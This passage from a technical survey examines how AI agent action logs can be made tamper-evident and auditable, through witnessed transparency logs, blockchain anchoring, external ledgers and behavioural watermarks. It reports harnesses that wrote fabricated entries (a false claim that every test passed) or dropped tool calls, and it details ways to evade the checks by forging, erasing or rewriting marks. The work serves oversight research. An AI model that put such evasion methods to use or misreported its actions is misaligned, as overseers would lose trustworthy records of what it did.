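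Witnesses must be independent of the operator and of one another. Readers must also know which log key to expect, since an operator could otherwise run a second log under a second key and have honest witnesses sign both. Certificate Transparency does not yet depend on witnesses. Chrome's policy requires receipts from several logs but not witness signatures on their checkpoints.

### Agent Flight Recorder

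Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain instead of witnesses. This is a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite.

Each event has eight fields. If an agent deleted a production database, an investigator would find the command the model proposed under intent, the safety checks and their verdicts under policy evaluation, and the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time under human approval. Execution records the exact command that ran, and effects records what it returned or changed. The other three fields record provenance. One lists the documents and earlier outputs the agent used and whether it was working in a test or production environment, another lists the versions of its code and tools, and the third names any other agent that delegated the task. Because intent and execution are separate, the investigator can see whether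 the command that ran was the one the model proposed.

These fields made simulated incidents easier to investigate. A text search for safety-check results returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the policy field returned only the relevant one. The baseline was plain JSON logging, so the comparison shows the value of structured fields more than the value of this particular recorder.

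The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, by default of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each epoch t and combines the tree's root M_t with the previous epoch root:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous root. The recorder sends R_t to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous root but no event data. To check one event in a 100-event epoch, a verifier needs seven hashes from the tree and the previous epoch root, 256 bytes in all. Deleting a whole epoch breaks the link from the next epoch.

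Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the parts one at a time, mostly on synthetic logs of up to 10,000 tool calls. Each row of the table adds a part to the row above.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Swaps detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
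| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports the full system's totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as its overhead. Compared with plain JSON, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, which a production system could do in the background. On five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event, but these runs had only 38 events in total, and none involved an approval or a delegation. In either case, the overhead is negligible compared with a tool call.

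The detection rates need careful interpretation. The Merkle trees closed the detection gap at the last event because the altered event no longer matched the leaf hash stored when the epoch was sealed. But an intruder who controls the machine could also replace that leaf and rebuild the tree. For the fork test, the researchers anchored the original log, recorded a second version and compared its roots with the anchored ones. All ten forks failed to match because any change to the events must produce a different root. The test confirms that the software works, but any other anchor that preserved the original roots would have revealed the same forks.

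### Blockchain, transparency log or timestamp

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways to anchor a log. One is a timestamping authority, a service that receives a hash and returns it signed with the current time.

| Anchor | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The log's operator | Not applicable | Zero |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | The signer's keys | Negligible |
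| Transparency log | The transparency log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium |

Their case for the blockchain rests on the third column. Two companies in a dispute may never have chosen a neutral party, and a public chain lets anyone check the record without one. This is a real advantage between strangers, but "nothing" is too strong. A verifier still has to know which contract on the chain and which recorder identity are official. Otherwise, the operator could anchor two histories under two identities and show each reader a different one. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish these details separately. They also acknowledge that the parties must arrange to obtain the events and proofs, since the chain stores only roots. Companies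 that can agree on all this in a legal contract can also name a transparency log and its witnesses there.

The comparison also leaves out witnesses, which reduce how much readers must trust a transparency log's operator. A timestamping authority protects less well against split views because it signs whatever hash it receives. An operator can have two versions of a log timestamped and show each reader only one. This weakness doesn't matter when the only question is the date of a single record.

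The researchers did not test a signed digest, transparency log or timestamping service against their system, so the table is based on argument rather than measurement. They concede that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. *NovaFabric* seals each agent run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only Merkle log, without a blockchain. It is designed so that outsiders can verify the result with standard tools, but no independent verifier has yet done so. Brömme favors blockchain anchoring but accepts the alternatives if their trust assumptions are explicit. He warns that when the organization running the agents also runs the append-only log, the log still depends on trust in that organization.

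A blockchain is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly when agents from organizations with no prior agreement deal with one another. In other cases, a witnessed transparency log protects against the same rewrites and split views.

### How often to anchor

An anchor protects only the events it covers. If the recorder anchors every 100 events and the agent produces one event per second, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history, plus the time the latest anchor takes to become final. Anchoring every 10 events cuts the 100 seconds to 10, and anchoring every 1,000 events extends it to about 17 minutes.

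Cost rises in proportion to the number of anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected prices from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Epochs of 10 would cost ten times as much, or $22.95 on the cheaper network, so price is little reason to leave long gaps between anchors there.

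Closing an epoch after a set number of events can still leave a long gap between anchors. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 50 minutes to fill an epoch of 100, and the five SWE-agent runs averaged fewer than eight events each. A recorder for such agents should also close an epoch after a fixed time and at the end of every run. Even then, the operator can hold back an anchor while changing the events it will cover, so the blockchain design also needs an outside watcher to notice when an anchor is late.

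Brömme suggests anchoring records according to risk: routine messages in periodic batches, but approvals, privilege changes and calls to outside tools immediately. For the riskiest actions, the harness could wait for the anchor before running the command. An intruder who got in through that command would then be too late to alter the record of who approved it.

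## What an intact log cannot show: missing and false entries

Frequent anchoring shortens the time in which an intruder can rewrite an entry, but it does not help if the entry was false or missing from the start. The harness hashes an entry only after composing it, so the chain can be valid even if the harness recorded something false or left something out.

Financial auditors test whether every event was recorded (completeness) separately from whether the recorded events happened (occurrence). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies both tests to agents' logs. Integrity is a separate property, which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) grades on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones. A log can reach the top of that scale with half of the agent's actions missing, so the paper measures coverage separately, as the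 share of relevant actions that appear in the log. It leaves open how an auditor could tell an approval step that never happened from one that the harness failed to record.

### Valid chains over false records

In *Hearsay*, their benchmark for the records of coding agents, Dai and colleagues gave aider, an open-source harness, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, which demonstrates a result already expected from how hashing works.

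Their findings about SWE-agent are more surprising because nobody had interfered with the harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call has an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Those records contained no false entries and no sign that a reply was missing.

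Across the whole study, 33 of 365 unaltered records had such gaps and would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is one of the 33.

None of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited offers a way to find out whether log entries are missing or false. Thirteen keep nothing an outsider could check, and the other three keep just an append-only log that the software itself writes, one of them with a checksum. A language model did the audit, reading the source code and citing the lines behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no record an outsider could check. The audit left out harnesses without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

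### How often readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false entry from the context. To measure this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks were based on production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the harnesses also attempted each task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

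For the reading test, the researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Three models and a panel of people then judged originals and altered copies separately, without knowing which was which.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
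| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the alterations but also rejected two in five clean records. Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, yet it still missed half of the alterations. Removed entries were especially hard to detect. DeepSeek caught 80% of the added entries but only 22% of the removed ones, and Claude caught 66% and 39%.

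The alterations were fairly careful. The researchers repaired their script until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance, though DeepSeek still did slightly better than chance on the same pairs. But when the script changed a test verdict, it left the error messages and exit code in place, which a competent forger would have changed too. Readers would probably catch fewer results rewritten by such a forger.

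The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek whether the aider records were faithful accounts of the runs. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could tell a record with an omission from an honest one. The invented sentence was easier to catch, and Claude flagged it in all 14 records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the same sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

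The three reader models were good at a different task, naming the software fault. They named it correctly in 74% to 91% of the runs when given the record, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. A correct diagnosis is therefore a poor sign that the reader has checked the record behind it.

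### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second record to compare with the harness's own. Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so their sandbox keeps a ledger at those two points. A proxy logs each request from the harness to the model and each reply, and the sandbox logs each process that starts and each file that changes. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest hash. Another small program copies the harness's record as it grows, so later edits to the file show up.

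A script then splits the harness's record into pieces, each holding one model message, one set of tool arguments or one tool output, and compares them with the ledger in both directions. A piece found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one found only in the record was fabricated or rewritten. For example, if the harness passes "failed" to the model but writes "passed" in its log, the script reports the log entry because the model never received that output. If the harness leaves the test run out of its log, the script reports the missing output.

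Each record format needs its own splitting rule, 15 to 26 lines long, and some need exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes. Exemptions written after seeing the false alarms can make any checker look accurate, so the researchers committed the rules and exemptions before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations in those records.

| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Clean records flagged for false entries |
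|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek, five harnesses, held out | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 1 of 115 |

The zero in the first row covers only the search for false entries. The search for missing entries flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent, and did so correctly, because the harness had dropped a tool call in each. It missed four other SWE-agent records with dropped calls, which fell below its reporting thresholds.

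The second row needs a caveat because the researchers' registered scoring script found only 3 of one harness's 8 omissions. The script could not properly read that harness's database export, and the researchers found all 8 after decoding it.

The false-alarm figure in the last row, where the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, is less reliable because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the checks would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records instead of one. The GPT-5.5 tests are better evidence that false alarms are rare. A lax rule could also produce few alarms, so the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of unrelated runs. The checks flagged all 199.

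### What could get past the ledger

A harness could bypass the ledger by reaching the model or the internet through another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the sandbox closed every network exit except the logging proxy and did not let the harness write to the environment side of the ledger. No outside connection succeeded. Without this isolation, the ledger would cover only the traffic the harness sent through the proxy.

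The harness could also give the model false test results. If it changes "failed" to "passed" before the model receives the result, the false result enters both the log and the model side of the ledger. Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it on fourteen tasks, eleven of which produced a failing result for it to replace. The environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This record exposed the false result in all eleven runs and raised no alarm in fourteen runs without tampering.

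The checks are weak on the last tool output of a run because the harness never sends it back to the model. In the first GPT-5.5 test, they missed two alterations, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output. The exit code can still contradict a false test result there, but it doesn't show what the output originally contained. The checks also don't cover the harness's prompts, so someone who knew the rules could hide an invented entry among them.

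In a further test, an attacking model with access to the rules and the ledger entries tried to add one undetected fabrication to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same run, and all of them passed because the checks tested only whether the sentence had appeared in the ledger. The researchers then limited most ledger entries to supporting one record entry each. This stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

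The operator of the sandbox could rewrite the ledger and the log together, leaving only the model provider's copy of the traffic as evidence. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The copies also omit exit codes, and they aren't independent when the company that runs the agent also provides the model.

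The overhead is modest. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, but the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewrite of each file.

But these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a closed sandbox. An agent that sends payments or books flights acts on other companies' computers, where the result can't be observed from the sandbox. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving each call be the second writer. It would sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a witnessed Merkle log. The agent's operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key.

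A set of receipts can also be incomplete. If the log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns only ten, each of the ten still passes its inclusion proof. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services publish to several logs. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Figuera also acknowledges that no services had adopted the scheme in 2026 and that services have little reason to adopt it.

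### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that no improvement to the harness's own log could replace a second writer. In their invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" that its agent sends. That claim is too vague to check, so the researchers narrow it. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 must fall within a permission that a person approved beforehand, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs its actions, an authorization server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

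Now consider two possible histories of that month. In history 1, the agent sent emails a and b, both with permission. In history 2, it also sent email c without permission and left it out of its log. Write L₁ and L₂ for the agent's signed, hash-chained log in the two histories, and V for any rule that turns a log into a verdict. Because the agent omitted c,

L₁ = L₂, and therefore V(L₁) = V(L₂)

The verdict "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a rule that must never be wrong can only return "undecidable". Signatures and chains don't change this, because they are part of L₁ and L₂. An outside checkpoint of the agent's log doesn't help either, because the entries, and therefore their hash, are the same in both histories. The argument applies whenever a violation could have happened without leaving a trace in someone else's records. A gateway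 that every email must pass through prevents this, because its log would contain c in history 2 but not in history 1.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence, because one counterexample is enough no matter how many other records are missing. In the case, the counterexample is an email to a press address. The gateway delivered it, but the authorization server's complete log has no permission for it. The only confirmation is in the agent's own chat interface.

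The case also includes a signed agent log that passes verification but lists only three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the same account. Zhao and colleagues leave open what explains the fourth, because the agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. The falsified aider records show that a harness can do both. Without the assumption, the log still can't justify "supported", because there are only more possible histories in which that verdict would be wrong, but the refutation becomes weaker. The gateway shows that the press email left a shared account, and only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry could be false, a person may have sent the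 email. A gateway that recorded which program sent each message would show whether the agent sent it.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that the independent writers are accurate and outside the control of the people under audit. In the email case, the server and gateway belong to other teams in the same firm. That may satisfy an internal auditor, but a customer in a dispute with the firm would be relying on three logs that all come from that firm.

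A single exception is also not always enough by itself to refute a claim of compliance. When the violation is a missing approval, the auditor needs a complete log of approvals to show that none was given. For one email in the case, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log, so the verdict is "undecidable". Violations of outright prohibitions are easier to prove. If the policy had banned all external email, the gateway's record of one such message from the agent would have been enough.

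A more basic limitation is that a rule fails the proof's standard if it could be wrong in even one possible history, whereas auditors normally accept a small risk of error. A long log with no violations, from a harness that has rarely dropped entries in tests, is some evidence that the agent followed the policy, even though the proof shows that such a log cannot settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling aside and have not yet tested the method on real records.

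Even a perfect gateway supports only the claim as written. For example, an agent that uploaded the same document to a public website would not violate a policy that covers only email.

### Why a robust mark does not help

A robust mark has the same limitation, because a detector can read it only from entries that exist. *TRACE* hides part of its signal in the agent's choice of action at each step. When its developers deleted 70% of the tool results from a large set of logs, the detection score fell from 11.34 to 4.06, still well above their threshold of 2. This resilience helps with attribution, but it also means that a positive result doesn't show that the log is complete. The failing test result could be among the deleted entries, and the detector would still link the log to the agent.

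That test removed only the results and left the agent's decisions in place. To detect a deleted decision, *TRACE* compares the log with a separate record of the actions the agent executed, so it too requires a second record. *AgentMark* (2026) similarly places its mark in the agent's planning choices, and a choice missing from the log adds nothing to the signal.

Zeng and colleagues assume the service that runs the agent and adds the marks is honest. A dishonest service could leave the failing test out of the log and then mark the remaining steps.

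## Robust marks carried by an agent's choices

A robust mark in an action log is carried mainly by the agent's choices of what to do next, so it can still identify the log's source after someone removes the signature.

### From words to tool calls

Robust marks for agents grew out of watermarks for text. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a list of probabilities. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key sorts the possible next tokens into a green and a red group, and the model slightly favors the green ones. A detector with the key checks whether the text has more green tokens than chance would produce. Other schemes use the key to draw the token, without changing the probabilities, and Google has used one of them in Gemini.

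These marks mostly disappear when a harness turns the model's text into log entries. *AgentMark* gives the example of a sentence about Alice bookmarking a post with a travel hashtag, which may enter the log only as the actions "bookmarking" and "tagging". Decisions are much scarcer than tokens. *TRACE* reports about 1.4 usable decisions per task on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call real-world web services. At many steps, only one tool makes sense, and pushing the agent toward another could make the task fail.

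Token watermarks remain useful when the log is lost but the text survives. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team its own key, so that an auditor with a register of the keys could tell which agent wrote each passage of the team's output. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two older text watermarks used in the same way.

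The researchers also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right in at most 4% of cases without the marks, 22% to 24% with them, and 33% to 54% when the names were present. The method assumes that the agents are honest and does not address forgery. It can show which agent wrote "all tests passed", but not whether any agent ran the tests.

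### An identifier in the choice of tool

*AgentMark*, from January 2026, hides an owner's identifier in an agent's planning. At each step, the agent lists the actions it could take next and gives each one a probability. The scheme then uses a secret key to choose among them without changing those probabilities.

Suppose the coding agent has just seen the tests fail. It gives a probability of 0.5 to editing the file, 0.3 to searching the repository and 0.2 to reading the file. An ordinary agent would draw at random from this list, but *AgentMark* draws in two stages. The key first picks a group of actions:

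- editing alone, with probability 0.2
- editing or searching, with probability 0.2
- editing, searching or reading, with probability 0.6

The agent then uses bits of the identifier, scrambled with the key so that they look random, to pick one action from the group with equal probability. It therefore edits the file with probability 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.5, the same as before. The same calculation gives 0.3 for searching and 0.2 for reading.

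A verifier who has the key and the logged probabilities can work out which group of actions the key selected, then recover the hidden bits from the action the agent took. A group of two actions carries one bit, a group of three carries one or two, and a group of one carries none.

To allow for missing steps, each hidden bit records whether a random selection of the identifier's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each surviving bit gives the verifier one equation, and it doesn't matter which bits survive as long as enough do. If the identifier has L bits and R hidden bits survive, the verifier recovers the identifier with probability at least 1 − 2^−(R−L). With R − L = 8, fewer than 1% of unmarked logs passed as marked.

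A 128-bit identifier therefore needs about 136 surviving bits. The scheme hid about 25 bits per task in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text commands, and 5 per task in ToolBench. At those rates, a verifier would need about six complete ALFWorld logs or 28 ToolBench logs from the same owner.

The mark barely affected the agent's success rate on ALFWorld's standard tasks, which was 89.3% with the mark and 89.5% without it. A green-and-red scheme applied to actions cut the rate to 78.8%. The guarantee covers only the probabilities that the agent states, which may differ from those it would act on if it weren't asked to state them.

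Rewriting is a greater problem. When *AgentMark*'s developers reworded what the agent had observed at each step, only 17% of marked steps still gave the right bits. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, point out that this test kept the keys fixed, so the loss came only from changes in the agent's stated probabilities. In real use, a key computed from reworded text would also be wrong. When Ji and colleagues renamed the tools in logs carrying *AgentMark*'s mark, the share of log batches with a detectable identifier fell from 77% to zero for a 64-bit identifier and from 97% to 63% for a 16-bit one.

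### A reseller who can edit the log

Some people who hold an agent's logs have good reason to alter them. *TRACE* (July 2026) considers a reseller that licenses a developer's agent and sells it under its own brand. The reseller stores every log for billing and can edit any of them before a verifier sees it. It might delete records that would reveal the developer, or reword results and rename tools to match that brand.

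Removing steps and renaming actions call for different keys. If each step's key depended on the step's number, removing an early step would renumber all later ones, and the verifier would compute the wrong key for each. If the key depended on the preceding action instead, only the step just after the gap would get the wrong key. But renaming an action would then change the next step's key, which wouldn't happen with a key based on step number.

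*TRACE* therefore places two marks in the same log. The selection channel is a signal in the agent's choice of action, and its key depends on the preceding action. The tally channel is a signal in the number of result records that follow each decision, and its key depends on the decision's position.

In the tally channel, a keyed coin toss sets a target of one or two result records for each decision. If the target is two, the software adds a record that repeats information already in the log, without calling a tool. An unmarked log would match each target by chance half the time, so its probability of matching 30 in a row is 2^−30, about one in a billion. Rewording or renaming records does not change how many there are, so it does not affect this signal.

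A log as short as the coding agent's gives much weaker evidence. *TRACE* does not count the action that ends a run, so the five entries contain at most four usable decisions. An unmarked log would match all four targets one time in 16.

### One keyed choice among three tools

The selection channel works like a race between the available actions. After the failed test run, the key combines the preceding action ("run the tests") with the name of each possible next action to produce a number r between 0 and 1. The number looks random to anyone without the key. The agent then takes the action with the lowest value of

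−ln(r) / P

where P is the probability it gave to that action. The table uses the same probabilities as before and made-up values of r.

| Next action | P | r | −ln(r) / P | Detector's score if the log shows this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | 0.5 | 0.80 | **0.45** | 1.61 |
| Search the repository | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.92 |
| Read the file | 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.99 | 0.60 |

Editing has the lowest value, so the agent edits the file. Dividing by P favors more likely actions by exactly the amount needed for the agent to choose each one with its original probability.

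The winner tends to have a high r, and the detector looks for this pattern. It recomputes r for the action in the log and gives that action a score of −ln(1 − r). If the key had no influence on the agent's choices, the scores would average 1. For n choices with a total score of X, the detector computes

z = (X − n) / √n

and reports a mark if z is above 2.

The signal is stronger when the agent's choices are less predictable. *TRACE* proves that a marked choice has an expected score of at least 1 + H/2, where H is the entropy of the choice in nats. Entropy is zero when the agent has only one possible action and highest when all the actions are equally likely. The three actions here have an entropy of 1.03, so the expected score is at least 1.51. The exact figure is 1.78, and about seven such choices would bring the expected z to 2. If the agent had two possible actions and were 99% sure of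 one, the expected score would be only 1.05, and it would take about 1,700 choices to reach the same z. If an agent nearly always runs the tests after an edit, that step therefore adds almost no signal.

If the reseller changes the logged action from editing to another action, the score falls from 1.61 to 0.92 for searching or 0.60 for reading. Actions that lost the race score below 1 on average, so enough substitutions make z negative, and adding more rewritten logs lowers it further.

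### Results under deletion and rewriting

*TRACE* tests its scheme with GPT-5.4-mini on ToolBench and ALFWorld, and compares it with *AgentMark* and a green-and-red scheme for actions. On ALFWorld's standard tasks, the agent succeeded 83.6% of the time with *TRACE*, 82.4% without a mark and 74.3% with the green-and-red scheme. On ToolBench, every scheme's success rate was within about two percentage points of the unmarked agent's.

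In the longer ALFWorld tasks, with 23 to 25 decisions each, a single log often contained enough evidence. With false alarms limited to 1%, the selection channel identified 87% to 94% of single marked logs and the tally channel 85% to 86%. On ToolBench, no scheme could reliably identify a single log, but the tally channel identified every batch of ten logs.

The researchers attacked ToolBench logs by deleting tool results at random or by having a language model replace the logged actions with other plausible ones. The table gives the resulting z scores.

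| Mark | Unaltered logs | 70% of results deleted | Heaviest rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-and-red | 7.09 | 2.80 | 0.29 |
| *AgentMark* | 15.85 | 8.67 | −4.04 |
| *TRACE*, selection channel | 11.34 | 4.06 | −3.51 |
| *TRACE*, tally channel | 14.34 | below 2 | 14.34 |

*TRACE* is the only scheme here that survived both attacks, although *AgentMark* withstood deletion better than either of *TRACE*'s channels. To hide both channels, the researchers had to delete 70% of the results and replace at least 60% of the actions, or delete 50% and replace 80%. The second combination brought the higher of the two scores down to 1.81, just below the threshold.

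These scores reveal little about a single log, because each one pools 118 to 127 logs. The deletion test also left every decision in place. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, ran a harder test, removing 30% of whole steps from ALFWorld logs. Of the remaining steps, 71% kept the right key when keys were based on the preceding action, as in *TRACE*, and all did when keys were based on the step number written in the log. However, renumbering the steps made all of those step-number keys wrong.

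*TRACE* argues that a reseller who wants to remove both marks has to ruin the logs it sells. The argument is weaker against a reseller who knows how the scheme works. It could delete only the records added in the tally channel, and its customers would lose nothing because those records only repeat earlier information. Every decision would then have one result record and would match its target only half the time, as in an unmarked log. The reseller could also remove the selection signal by replacing enough of the logged actions.

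*TRACE* responds that the edited log would no longer match the developer's own record of the run, but it assumes this comparison would be possible and does not test it. A developer with such a record could also prove much of its case by comparing the actions directly, without a watermark.

The tally channel also makes logs longer. It added 11 to 12 records to each ALFWorld task, or about one for every two decisions.

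### Copying and learning a mark

An attacker may also want to put a mark on a log that the owner's agent never produced. In image watermarking, *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) showed how to copy a mark from one picture to another without the key or any knowledge of the algorithm. The method filters the marked image to estimate the watermark, adjusts the estimate to suit the second image and adds it there. Deguillaume and colleagues give the example of a forger who copies the watermark from a real passport onto a fake one. They conclude that a robust mark open to this attack cannot authenticate a document, and suggest making the mark depend on the content of the image.

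The marks on agent logs depend on content, but the same situations recur from run to run. In the worked example, editing the file after a test run has an r of 0.80 every time, because the key depends only on the preceding action. The agent will edit after every test run unless it gives searching more than twice the probability of editing, or reading more than three times. *TRACE* preserves the agent's probabilities for each individual choice, but someone who compares many logs could notice the habit and imitate it without knowing the key.

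Rahaman and colleagues tested this kind of forgery in October 2026. Their attackers studied up to 200 marked ALFWorld logs, estimated which actions the mark favored in each situation, and changed the actions in 50 unmarked logs to match. The researchers repeated the attack with four kinds of key. One imitated the scheme in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), which bases each key on recent actions and can check a log without the step numbers.

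| What the key depends on | Forgeries that passed as marked by the owner (of 50) | Forgeries from which the verifier recovered the owner's identifier (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, similar to *AgentMark* | 17 | 8 |
| Three preceding actions, as in An and colleagues' scheme | 9 | 4 |
| General meaning of recent observations | 41 | 21 |
| General meaning of recent observations and a new session number | 1 | 0 |

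The logs the attackers studied included marked versions of the same tasks, which helped them considerably. The experiment also tested the choice of key in isolation, not the complete earlier schemes. It still shows that an observer can forge a mark without knowing the key, which *TRACE* assumes a reseller cannot do. The four keys tested did not include *TRACE*'s, which is based on the preceding action.

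Rahaman and colleagues propose the session number in the last row as the defense in their scheme, AgentAnchor. Each run gets a new public number, which goes into the key together with the owner's secret and the general meaning of the last three observations. Knowing the favored actions in one session then doesn't help anyone work out those in the next.

To test a log, the verifier compares the log's score with the scores from at least 999 random keys. If the session number is new, a forger's chance of passing is at most about one in 1,000 per attempt. The researchers ran 672 such checks on forgeries and found one false detection, where up to 0.67 were expected. When attackers could study logs from the same sessions they were forging, 44 of 50 forgeries passed and 25 yielded the owner's identifier.

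The session number makes the mark easier to remove. When the researchers deleted or replaced the number, the verifier could not detect the mark in any of the 50 logs. So someone other than the log's holder, such as the marketplace where the agent works, needs to issue and record the numbers. AgentAnchor also does not prevent replay, in which an attacker presents a genuine log a second time.

*AgentAnchor* changes the agent's behavior more than *AgentMark* or *TRACE* does. On average, it shifts 38 percentage points of probability from some actions to others at each marked step, and Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the agent performs as well with the mark as without it. In return, the verifier recovered the right identifier from 42 of 50 single ALFWorld logs and from all ten batches of five logs. On WebShop, a simulated online store with fewer usable choices, it recovered the identifier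 from 13 of 30 single logs and from all six batches.

Ji and colleagues combined protection against forgery with protection against renaming. They grouped tools by meaning and placed the mark in the choice of group, so that a renamed tool would usually stay in the same group. They detected the mark in 49% to 66% of rewritten ToolBench batches, compared with 5% to 17% for a mark tied to exact names. But grouping lowered the detection rate in unaltered logs from 100% to between 71% and 84%.

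If the groups are public, an attacker can learn from a single log which ones the mark favors, and every forgery in the test passed. Keeping the groups secret reduced the share of forgeries that passed to 21%, and a finer secret division reduced it to 1.2%, about the rate of false alarms. But the renaming and forgery tests used different settings, so they do not show that one version of the scheme can achieve both results.

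Secret groups don't help when an attacker reuses the agent's own steps. Ji and colleagues recorded which action followed which in genuine marked logs and chained these pairs into new sequences. Between 76% and 98% of the forgeries passed, about the same rate as the owner's genuine logs. Shuffling copied steps at random destroyed the mark, but chaining kept the links between neighboring actions that the detector checks. The researchers describe this attack as unsolved, and they did not test whether an agent could have carried out the forged sequences.

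### Erasing a mark by small changes

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that an attacker can erase any strong watermark without the key or any knowledge of the scheme, assuming the attacker can judge an output's quality and make small random changes that often preserve it. The attacker makes one such change, keeps it if the quality is still acceptable, and repeats this many times. Eventually the output depends so little on the original that the detector treats it like any unmarked output.

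*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the conditions in more detail. One is that a series of such changes can turn any acceptable output into any other without producing an unacceptable one along the way. Otherwise, the attacker's output might stay close to the marked original.

Action logs seem vulnerable to this attack. In *TRACE*'s tests, a language model replaced logged actions, which is the kind of change the proof requires. A reseller could check after each change whether the log is still a plausible account of the task.

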